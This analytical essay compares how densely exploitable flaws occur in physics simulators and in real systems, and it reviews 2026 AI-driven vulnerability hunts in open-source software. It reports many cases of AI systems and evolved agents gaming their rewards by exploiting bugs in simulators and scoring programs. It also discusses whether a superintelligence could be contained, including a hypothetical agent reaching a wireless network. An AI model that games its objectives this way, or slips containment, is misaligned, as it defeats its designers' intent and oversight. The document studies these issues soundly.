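# Density of exploitable flaws in real-world systems compared with simulators

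## The question and how density can be measured

AI systems that learn by trial and error in physics simulators often earn high scores by exploiting an error in the simulator instead of doing the task. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal but not its purpose. Whether it will matter much outside simulators depends partly on how many usable flaws real systems contain, and on how much money or effort it takes to find one. Computer security, tax law and finance each provide some evidence, but in different units, so the evidence is hard to compare.

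A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, it clipped one leg into the other, and a quirk of the Box2D physics engine pushed it along with "phantom forces". A natural objection is that we should learn nothing from this trick about an agent that handles real objects, because the real world has no simulator bugs and solid legs do not pass through each other.

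*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, raises this objection and answers it. It traces the underlying problem to the designer's false belief about how the simulator's physics worked, which the agent exploited, rather than to the bug itself. Its example is an AI system that manages road traffic. The designers might wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, and a clever enough agent could discover one. They would probably make this assumption without ever thinking about it. Krakovna and colleagues expect more such oversights as tasks become too complex for a designer to consider every detail.

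This defeats the objection as stated, and there are also a few cases from physical systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm (a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best) to configure a real circuit board, with no simulator involved. They wanted an oscillator with a steady 25 kHz signal, and they had removed the capacitors that normally set the timing. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating stably. It used tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which held steady for the two milliseconds over which the scoring program sampled the output.

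So openings of this kind exist outside simulators, but this doesn't show that they are common. The traffic example is hypothetical, and it doesn't establish how many flaws a real system has or whether an agent could reach them. A city's routing system might have thousands of flaws, or one that somebody stumbles on every ten years. And an agent that can only change the timing of traffic lights can't use a flaw in the city's payroll server.

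Lists of past cases don't settle this either. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, but nobody reports the searches in which an agent finds no shortcut, so the list can't show how often searches succeed. Simulators may also dominate such lists mainly because they are easier for an AI system to search, whether or not they contain more flaws. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) that an AI system could only begin to search where somebody had formalised the rules, the goal and the feedback, as in chess or a simulated world. He thought the ambiguity of most other systems would protect them in the near term. If he was right, the shortage of real-world cases in 2021 was poor evidence that the real world has few flaws.

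That protection has since weakened, because reasoning models now take on tasks described in ordinary language. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how often such models exploit flaws in their instructions in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. This exploitation rate in settings the researchers selected is a different quantity from the number of exploitable flaws in an unselected system.

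### Rich domains and working options

The most sweeping claim that exploitable flaws are abundant comes from *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular options for people to search out all the best strategies, and if people do not know enough about how it works to easily rule out an outcome. His example is a real-world game of chess. The rules allow a few dozen moves in a typical position, but a player at an actual board can also annoy, bribe or drug the opponent, switch pieces while they look away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The most extreme option on the list is to turn badly designed circuits into a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent there.

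The essayist Gwern Branwen made a similar point in a discussion with David Manheim (Davidmanheim on the forum LessWrong). Branwen observed that only particular implementations of chess exist in the real world. Against a particular piece of chess software, the winning strategy might be a series of odd twitches that corrupts the program's memory before the opponent has moved a pawn.

Yudkowsky uses the claim to argue that people should assume at least one chance in three that a superintelligence is "cognitively uncontainable" if its options are more complicated than those of a machine confined to questions of proof in standard set theory. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates the idea with tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, unless that player can also act on the world outside the game. The argument is about what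 people can safely assume. It is a good reason for caution when designing containment, but it contains no estimate of how many of the options on the chess list would work. Some might fail, because referees watch for switched pieces and most players would notice that they had been drugged.

A large domain can contain more winning moves than a small one and still make them harder to find. Suppose a small domain has ten moves, one of which wins, and a large domain has a million, 100 of which win. A blind searcher needs about ten tries to find a winning move in the small domain and about 10,000 in the large one.

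How much this helps a capable agent depends on how far it can improve on blind search. Manheim argued that extra intelligence helps less and less where the space of options grows exponentially, because the solutions become so rare. A smarter agent will find many good solutions that people miss if those solutions resemble move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised experts but which the program found without trying everything. If they instead resemble perfect play in chess endgames, which computers get from exhaustive tables, the agent would have to search a space too large even for it. But Manheim also noted that salesmen easily find efficient enough routes through many cities, even though planning the shortest route is formally intractable. This seems to favour attackers, who seldom need the best way into a system.

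Some options are unusable because nobody can control their effects. Notes on the same Arbital page give the example of a pebble thrown on Earth. The pebble's gravity pulls on the Moon, but not in any way an agent could usefully control. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes a more general limit. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially with time, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only the same fixed amount of time. Detailed weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable in the same way, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. Their limit applies to schemes that need a long and exact forecast, so it rules out the exotic options on Yudkowsky's list but not mundane ones such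 as bribing a referee, which needs hardly any forecasting.

*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on the hacker's way of thinking from Branwen's website, gives a better structural reason to expect flaws. People describe systems in terms of doors, permissions and passwords, but the systems consist of plasterboard, laminated badges and bits, none of which has "permission" as a property. Unintended routes therefore "must exist unless carefully engineered away". One of the essay's examples is a burglar who wanted to get into a hotel manager's guarded office and realised that he could cut through the wall from the suite next door. The argument that flaws exist is hard to fault, but it allows for routes being engineered away. In some fields people do this, at great expense, and finding out how far they have succeeded requires counting the flaws that remain.

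### Flaws, exploits and defenders

Counting flaws requires fixed definitions. A *flaw* is a property of a system that lets someone get a result its designers meant to prevent. An *exploit* is a working way of using a flaw. A *defender* is anyone who looks for flaws to close them, or who detects and stops their use. An *open flaw* is one that somebody can use now, because defenders have not found it or nobody has installed the fix.

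Schneier's example of the 2015 Volkswagen scandal fits these terms well. The flaw was that a car's computer could detect when an emissions test was under way. The exploit was engine software that behaved differently during tests. Regulators were the defenders, and the flaw went unfixed for years.

A *loophole* is a flaw in written rules that someone can use without breaking them as written. Ordinary tax avoidance uses loopholes, but Volkswagen's trick did not, because it broke the law. In a piece for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schneier described the tax code as a set of algorithms with inputs and outputs, in which loopholes are the flaws, avoidance strategies are the exploits, and accountants and tax attorneys are the hackers. The analogy is mostly sound, but it is less clear what the writers of a tax code meant. The designer of a password check plainly meant to keep strangers out, while a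 legislature has many members, some of whom may have wanted the loophole.

### Three measures that can disagree

*Density* is how common flaws are, and it means little without a unit. Software engineers often count flaws per thousand lines of code. Someone who audits many separate systems may prefer the share of systems with at least one flaw. An attacker, or someone who funds defence, cares more about the number of flaws found per dollar spent searching.

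These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group has 100 small programs of 1,000 lines each, running on other people's machines, and another has 100 large programs of 100,000 lines each that anyone can download and study. Ten of the small programs contain 20 flaws each and the other 90 contain none, while every large program contains ten. A thorough search finds every flaw and costs $500 per thousand lines for the small programs, because the searcher must probe live systems carefully, and $10 per thousand lines for the large ones.

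| Measure | Small programs | Large programs |
|---|---|---|
| Total lines | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Total flaws | 200 | 1,000 |
| Flaws per thousand lines | 2 | 0.1 |
| Share of programs with a flaw | 10% | 100% |
| Cost of searching everything | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Flaws found per $1,000 of search | 4 | 10 |

The small programs have twenty times as many flaws per line as the large ones. But an attacker who must get into one particular program has a one-in-ten chance of finding any flaw if it is small and is certain to find some if it is large. Searching the large programs also finds two and a half times as many flaws per dollar. If a flaw in a small program is worth $1,000 to whoever exploits it and a flaw in a large one is worth $100, however, the small programs return $4 for each dollar of search and the large ones only $1. Each measure is useful for a different person's question,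 and none of them is the true density.

All three measures miss flaws that nobody has found. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, by staying on the first level, eating a monster that causes hallucinations, and waiting until a nearby creature took on the Oracle's appearance, which the scoring program accepted. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had missed this flaw. The researchers suspected that their agent explored more thoroughly because a language model had shaped its rewards. A count made with the earlier algorithms would have left the flaw out, so a published density is closer to a minimum, based on the search methods available at the time.

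### Five questions for any system

Even with a perfect count of flaws, an agent would not know whether searching for them is worthwhile. That depends on the same five factors in a simulator, a bank or a stock exchange: how common flaws are, what the agent loses when an attempt fails, who else is searching, how fast defenders fix flaws, and what the agent gains from exploiting one.

*Position* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which interactions are "consequence-free", meaning that the program records what happens but nobody suffers a real loss or an irreversible effect. The experimenter can also reset the simulator to any state, sample several outcomes of the same action, and run copies side by side (up to 1,024 in one training method the paper discusses). A deployed agent has a single environment and faces the consequences of its actions there.

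The difference can outweigh density. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a success is worth $1 million, and an attempt costs $1. The average attempt then gains about $1,000, so the agent should keep trying. If each failure also costs $10,000, through a fine, a closed account or an alerted guard, the average attempt loses about $9,000, even though the number of flaws is the same. Attackers have the simulator's advantages with some real systems, however. For example, anyone can copy open-source software onto a private machine and attack the copy as often as they like.

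Other searchers affect what is left to find, because rivals may take the profit first and defenders may close the flaw. Schneier expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, because they can use the same tools to repair software, tax codes and financial systems before deploying them. He worried more about the transition, when old rules and old code are still in force. He also asked whether an AI system would find dozens or thousands of unknown loopholes in the world's tax codes, and said that nobody knows.

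The number of flaws open at a given moment depends on how quickly they are repaired. In a steady state, it is roughly the rate at which new flaws appear multiplied by the average time each stays open. If ten appear every month and each stays open for six months, an attacker can choose among about 60. If defenders close each one within a week, about two are open at any time, even though the designers introduce just as many flaws as before. This assumes that defenders find the flaws. Faster repair achieves much less where flaws are so plentiful that fixing the known ones barely lowers the number left. Security researchers disagree about whether flaws are that plentiful.

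Yield varies more than any of the other quantities, and counts of flaws usually ignore it. Such counts give equal weight to a bug that lets a visitor change the colour of a web page and a bug that lets a visitor empty a bank account. Yield also depends on the agent's goal. The walker's leg trick was very useful to a program scored on distance travelled, but useless to anyone else.

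## Physics simulators: why they are full of exploitable errors

The walking robot's leg trick worked because objects in a physics simulator don't move continuously. The simulator stores their positions and velocities and updates them in time steps of a few thousandths of a second. In each step, it calculates the forces on every object, changes the velocities, moves the objects and checks whether any of them now overlap. Errors can enter at every stage, and a policy (the rule, usually a neural network, by which a simulated robot chooses its actions) can exploit any error that raises its score.

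### Free energy from time steps

The simplest way to carry out a step is the Euler method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant until the step ends. For a weight on a frictionless spring, this assumption creates energy from nothing. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, h the length of a step and ω the frequency of the oscillation in radians per second, so that the acceleration is −ω²x. One Euler step then gives:

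- new x = x + hv
- new v = v − hω²x

The weight's energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²). With the new values in that formula, the terms containing xv cancel, and the result is the old energy multiplied by 1 + (ωh)².

A real undamped spring would keep its energy constant. With ωh = 0.1, the simulated spring's energy grows by 1% at every step, so after 100 steps, or a little over one and a half oscillations, it has 2.7 times the energy it started with. With half the step length, the energy still grows 1.65-fold over the same simulated time, which now takes 200 steps. The error is much worse for faster motion. If the frequency doubles and the step stays the same, the energy grows about 50-fold in 100 steps.

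Some of the best-known simulated creatures exploited this kind of error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who run evolution inside computers. One account is about Karl Sims, who evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in the 1990s and wanted them to swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movements. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Twitching worked because, as with the spring, the error grows with the speed of the motion relative to the time step, although the factor of 50 doesn't carry over to a jointed swimmer.

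The spring's energy no longer builds up if the program calculates the new velocity first and uses it to move the weight. In the example, the energy then varies by only about 5% either way. Modern engines use better methods than Sims's first one, but the choice of method still affects results. *PhySA* (2026), a study of how to reward humanoid robots for smooth movement, found that a gain in smoothness from one simulator did not carry over to others. A test within a single engine, MuJoCo, suggested that the integration scheme (the rule for carrying out a step) was a major source of the difference.

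### Contact, overflow and missing physics

Contact is harder to simulate than free motion. In one time step, a foot can move from just above the floor to several millimetres below it, and the program then has to push it out. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two widely used engines do this. PhysX treats contact as hard and removes the overlap within the step, unless the user caps the speed at which it separates objects. MuJoCo treats contact as soft and spreads the removal over several steps. Removing the overlap within one step can require high speeds, such as 5.4 metres per second to clear 21.5 mm in 4 milliseconds. In one episode, a robot had just put a can down in a basket when the can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it.

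The push a simulator applies to separate overlapping objects can give a creature free energy. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that Nick Cheney and others evolved in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps long enough for their undersides to sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The corrective push then let them vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor. Sims's creatures had evolved a cruder version of this exploit when he tried to evolve jumping. They triggered a collision bug by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, and the bug threw them into the air.

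Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for its space can overflow and roll over to zero. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but solutions with almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force so large that it would presumably have torn a real plane apart, but the calculation sometimes overflowed and recorded the force as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

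Sometimes the programmer left something out, such as a limit on a motor's torque or a rule against two atoms sharing a location. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and whose energy model had already passed careful checks. The evolutionary algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the model scored as very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but they gave up on the collaboration after the algorithm found another high-scoring arrangement that broke a different physical law.

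Current simulators also leave out some physics, sometimes deliberately. Isaac Gym, which gives up some physical accuracy for speed, sets the rotor inertia of motors to zero by default, so their spinning parts don't resist changes in speed. *SKooP* (2026), a paper on legged robots, notes that setting it to zero causes failure in MuJoCo. Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues write in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* that current contact models often oversimplify or relax basic physical principles.

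### How common the errors are

We can't calculate a rate of exploitable errors from these stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, chose from 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection favours striking cases and, like DeepMind's list, leaves out searches that found no exploits. It also doesn't record how many simulators the contributors had used. But there is a bias in the other direction too, because researchers who find an exploit usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so ordinary papers leave out many cases. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

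Zhou and colleagues come closer to measuring how common these errors are. They built a tool that records every physics step and flags any object that, on contact, starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. For one policy on the benchmark RoboTwin, which runs on PhysX, 80 of 2,060 episodes (about 4%) contained such an error. On RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, a different policy had errors in 7 of 40 episodes. On two MuJoCo benchmarks, errors were rarer (5 of 300 episodes on RoboCasa and 2 of 400 on LIBERO) and the objects moved more slowly.

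This is a rate of errors per episode, not a density of exploitable flaws. There is no sign that the policies looked for the errors, and RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which don't search for anything, failed in the same way. On the five worst tasks, the researchers replayed the first policy's flagged episodes with a speed limit on the ejected object. This turned 21 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. So without a search, the errors caused more failures than successes, but a search that rewards high scores would keep the errors that lead to success.

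The result also depends heavily on whether one counts episodes with errors or the defects that cause them. Zhou and colleagues traced the ejections to a single fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX 5.3.1, which made the engine register an overlap of about two centimetres between a can and a thin basket wall that weren't touching. With the smaller threshold of version 5.4.0, the number of episodes with an error on the five tasks fell from 12 in 100 to none for one policy, and from 10 to 1 for another. Roughly one defect therefore accounted for almost all the episodes with errors.

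### Why search finds them

Exploits still turn up in the simulators that robotics researchers use now. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot and a matching MuJoCo simulation. In their early experiments, policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet, which slid the simulated robot forward. Sims's swimmers twitched to much the same effect some thirty years earlier, but the ant's exploit came from the contact model.

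One reason is the number of attempts simulation allows. The team trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, which would have taken a single real robot more than three years. Many simulated robots can also train in parallel, feedback is quick, and failures damage no hardware.

Trial and error is possible on a physical robot, but it is harder than in a simulator. The physical Open Ant costs about $2,200 in parts and learned to walk from scratch in roughly an hour. But its motors can overheat, a leg broke during one experiment, and the legs caught in the cables often enough that people had to step in. The robot also wore holes in its feet, and walking on the fibreboard floor produced a fine dust that changed the friction. A simulator doesn't include such changes unless somebody programs them. Zhou and colleagues could rebuild a simulated scene, apply the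 recorded commands and reproduce the episode bit for bit. An exploit that works once in such a system will work every time until somebody changes the code.

A policy's score in simulation is its real quality plus the simulator's error, so picking the highest of several thousand scores also favours policies whose scores are too high. Lupu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they tested a sample of their policies on the robot. All of them walked in roughly the right direction, but the best one in simulation ranked sixth on hardware.

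The effect can be far stronger in simulators that learn from recordings of a robot instead of calculating forces. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines such simulators for a robot called ANYmal D. They were trained on 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which included a fall. The simulators predicted unseen recordings accurately, but they almost never predicted falls for policies trained in them. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 physics-based test episodes. The states and commands these policies relied on were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy.

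An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because it checks the simulator where the robot usually goes, while the search goes elsewhere. This case is the most worrying of the recent ones because the simulator looked good by the measure most people would check first.

### Repairs between runs

Researchers look for exploits and remove them between runs, but during a run nobody watches for suspicious twitching and closes the loophole behind it. Sims patched his simulator, and his creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics. Lupu and colleagues sent rapid motor commands to the simulated robot, checked whether it slid, and changed the softness and damping of its contacts until it didn't. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which presents a framework for training robots, describes the whole process as iterative, because the learned behaviour is "often irregular in unexpected ways" and people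 then have to adjust the rewards.

Flaws are sparse if fixing the known ones noticeably lowers the number left, and dense otherwise. The flaws in the simulations of Sims's creatures, the Open Ant and RoboTwin's baskets look sparse, since a few changes were enough to get sensible behaviour or to remove nearly all the errors. Those in the carbon model look denser, because a new exploit replaced the old one immediately, though two rounds are weak evidence. These judgements apply only to the search methods in use, as the NetHack agent showed.

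Even in a simulator, a flaw can persist after a fix is released, because users may still be running an older version. When Zhou and colleagues traced RoboTwin's errors, it was still running on PhysX 5.3.1, although version 5.4.0 already had the safer threshold.

### The same tricks on real hardware

The foot-jittering gait did not work on the physical Open Ant, as expected, because a real foot can't get energy from a rounding error or a late collision check. According to Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), the gap between simulators and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour, and slow physical feedback also helps. Ordinary skills often transfer to real robots. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes policies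 that walked on a real humanoid without further training, after practice in a simulator that disturbed the joint torques. Such random disturbances probably also make exploits harder to learn, since an exploit that needs one exact error no longer earns rewards when the physics keeps changing.

When a simulator exploit fails in the real world, the failure is weaker evidence than it seems that real systems in general lack such flaws, though physics surely rules out free energy. A simulator exploit is, almost by definition, a place where the simulator and the world differ, so it was always going to fail in the world. To find out whether the world contains other flaws that the simulator lacks, somebody has to run the search on real hardware from the start.

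In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells on a reprogrammable chip, an experiment reported in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components, although each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals it had to time. Many people thought this was impossible. The final circuit appeared to do it perfectly, and only 32 of the cells affected its performance. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

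The circuit was delicate, but less so than people sometimes suggest. It worked across the 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the configurations to another part of the chip, the best one lost about 7% of its score, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit was not strictly an exploit, because it did what Thompson had asked, but it shows that real hardware contains usable effects that a designer would neither plan for nor notice.

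The evolved radio comes closer to an exploit, because it scored well without being a stable oscillator. Bird and Layzell explain in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that a network of transistors almost never oscillates by chance, so Layzell had to reward a strong output even when it was only noise. This gave evolution something to build on, but it also let circuits score well by amplifying signals they hadn't generated. Still, 10 of 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of these stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and circuits in earlier experiments had relied on the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground.

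Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could practically have produced the radio, because its programmer would have had to decide in advance that radio waves could affect the circuit. They also report a failed transfer from reality to simulation: the true oscillators did not oscillate when simulated, even with all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the real circuit. A failed transfer in either direction shows only that the two systems differ. If a failed transfer from simulator to robot proved that reality has no exploitable flaws, this one would prove that simulators have none, which is plainly false.

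The laws of physics held throughout both hardware experiments. The evolved circuits relied on effects missing from the engineers' simplified picture of the hardware, in which unconnected cells don't influence each other and a circuit board doesn't act as an aerial.

Both experiments also gave evolution most of the advantages of a simulator. No configuration could damage Thompson's chip, each trial took five seconds, and a reset wiped out the effects of the previous trial. The algorithm tested 50 circuits per generation for 5,000 generations, making about 250,000 attempts in two to three weeks, unattended. Few physical systems allow this, and a robot that wears holes in its own feet does not. Software is the important exception. The Interconnects essay points out that for agents in the digital world, the simulator and the real environment are the same thing, so a trick that works in training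 doesn't have to transfer from one to the other.

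## Open-source software: what AI bug hunts found in 2026

Attackers can search open-source software for flaws much as they would search a simulator, on private copies where nobody else sees the failed attempts. AI has made this search very fast. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes using a model from the AI company Anthropic to run full security scans of 230 code repositories in three days in August.

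Anthropic has published detailed counts from its own search for *vulnerabilities* (software flaws that affect security). The search is part of Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic thought its model Claude Mythos Preview was too easy to misuse for a general release, so it first gave access to about 50 partner organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

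### From candidate to fix

The search starts with a list of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that its Claude models produce, before anyone checks it. One of six outside security firms then takes a candidate, tries to reproduce the problem, judges how severe it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after the code). Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, in some cases because they asked for them. The maintainers decide whether to write a fix. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

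| Stage | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Suspicions that nobody has necessarily checked |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside firm examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firm judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087, in 680 projects | 1,862 reports from the firms and 3,225 sent without their check |
| Patched | 629 | Reported vulnerabilities for which maintainers released a fix |

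Most of the reports to maintainers skipped the review, so the reported bugs are not a subset of the confirmed ones. Of the 6,009 confirmed findings, 1,862 had reached maintainers. The others include bugs still waiting to be reported and bugs that were already known. About 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the list, had neither gone through a firm's review nor reached a maintainer. Anthropic blames this on a shortage of human reviewers.

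The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, or about 6,000 bugs, some of them duplicates. The full list could contain several times as many real bugs. It would contain nearly 36,000 if the same share of all candidates were real, but the firms didn't review a random sample. The programme gives priority to findings that look severe, and the rest may be weaker.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported vulnerabilities. This share is a poor measure of how many reports were correct, because fixes take time and Anthropic may miss those that maintainers release without announcing them. In May, high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches for May 22, so the share has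 risen from 6%. It may be a poor measure of correctness, but a released patch is the best evidence in the table that a finding mattered, because the people who know the code thought it worth changing.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The 94.2% includes findings that Anthropic labels "won't fix", which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair. The outside firms judge whether a bug exists, and Anthropic learns only later whether the maintainer considers it worth fixing.

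One reason a bug may not be exploitable is that attackers can't reach it. Suppose a function in a shared library writes past the end of its memory when given a negative length, but every program that uses the library checks the length first. A test that calls the function directly with a negative length will crash it every time, but an attacker who can only send data to those programs can't trigger the bug. The bug could become dangerous if somebody writes a program without the check.

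The other is that the bug lies outside the project's security boundary, which separates trusted people from untrusted ones. Suppose a malformed settings file can make a program run any command, but only the computer's owner can edit that file. The bug gives the owner no new power. The designers never meant to prevent this, so the bug isn't a flaw in the sense defined earlier.

In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it on the project's behalf to scan the 178,000 lines of code in curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, the project's security team kept only one of the five, with a low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary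 bug.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so he had reason to be unimpressed. But the Mythos scan was a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities remained. By November, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

A larger test came that month, after the project enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects. The scanner sent 45 vulnerability reports. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

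Of the reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The 11% doesn't refute Anthropic's 94.2%, because the scanner itself had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, while the firms mostly saw findings that looked serious. Curl had also recently raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

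### Inflated severity and an untidy ledger

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgement where an expert would write a more careful prompt.

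Some inflation would appear even if Claude's errors were random, because a programme that prioritises the highest ratings will select many findings that Claude rated too high. Similarly, picking the best of several thousand simulated robots favours those that perform better in simulation than they would in reality. Maintainers also use project-specific rules that Claude doesn't see when it assigns a rating. Only some findings have maintainers' ratings, so the gap might differ across the full list.

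Anthropic's comparisons with the outside firms are more favourable but inconsistent. By May 22, the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical. The November dashboard shows that the firms placed 1,373 of 1,430 such findings (96%) in the top two categories.

Claude's ratings may have improved, but the two comparisons also cover different findings. The November comparison includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of what it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic would have been less likely to list a finding that a firm had rejected or downgraded. The May figure is therefore the better test of Claude's judgement, and it implies that more than a third of the alarming ratings were wrong. Even in November, the firms agreed with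 only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, although they rated most of the other findings "high".

Garrity also found that the dashboard counted 421 findings as patched when the ledger showed 202 as fixed. Garrity's earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), had noted a similar gap in June, with 27 fixed findings on the ledger and 88 advisories announced. The later ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed, which made Garrity doubt the rate at which the firms confirmed findings.

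Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts the finding, when the finding duplicates a known issue, or when an edit to the entry's details creates a new entry, so a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the finding was wrong. The mismatched totals are a more serious problem, and Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reports were duplicates. The counts show that hundreds of projects contained real vulnerabilities, but they are probably not accurate enough to support a comparison that depends on a difference of 10 or 20%.

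### What other searches found

Mozilla, which develops the web browser Firefox, used Mythos Preview to find 271 security bugs in its own code, and fixed them in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives their ratings as 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

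Firefox had been through years of automated testing and outside research, yet the bugs Mozilla published as examples include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Mozilla's high ratings are not directly comparable with curl's. Mozilla rates a bug high if it can occur during normal use, such as visiting a web page, and causes a crash that an attacker might be able to exploit. Mozilla usually doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit it. A browser also runs code from any website its user visits, which probably puts more of its bugs within an attacker's reach.

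Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, used the same model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The density of bugs can't be calculated without knowing how much code was searched.

GitHub and its owner Microsoft put far more effort into filtering. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. The scanner, MDASH, uses separate AI agents to scan the code, debate the findings, test them and remove duplicates (InfoQ, 2026). According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, GitHub's security team then removed further duplicates,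 and seven Microsoft researchers checked what remained, spending about two days on each project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 and included 14 of the fixes in releases.

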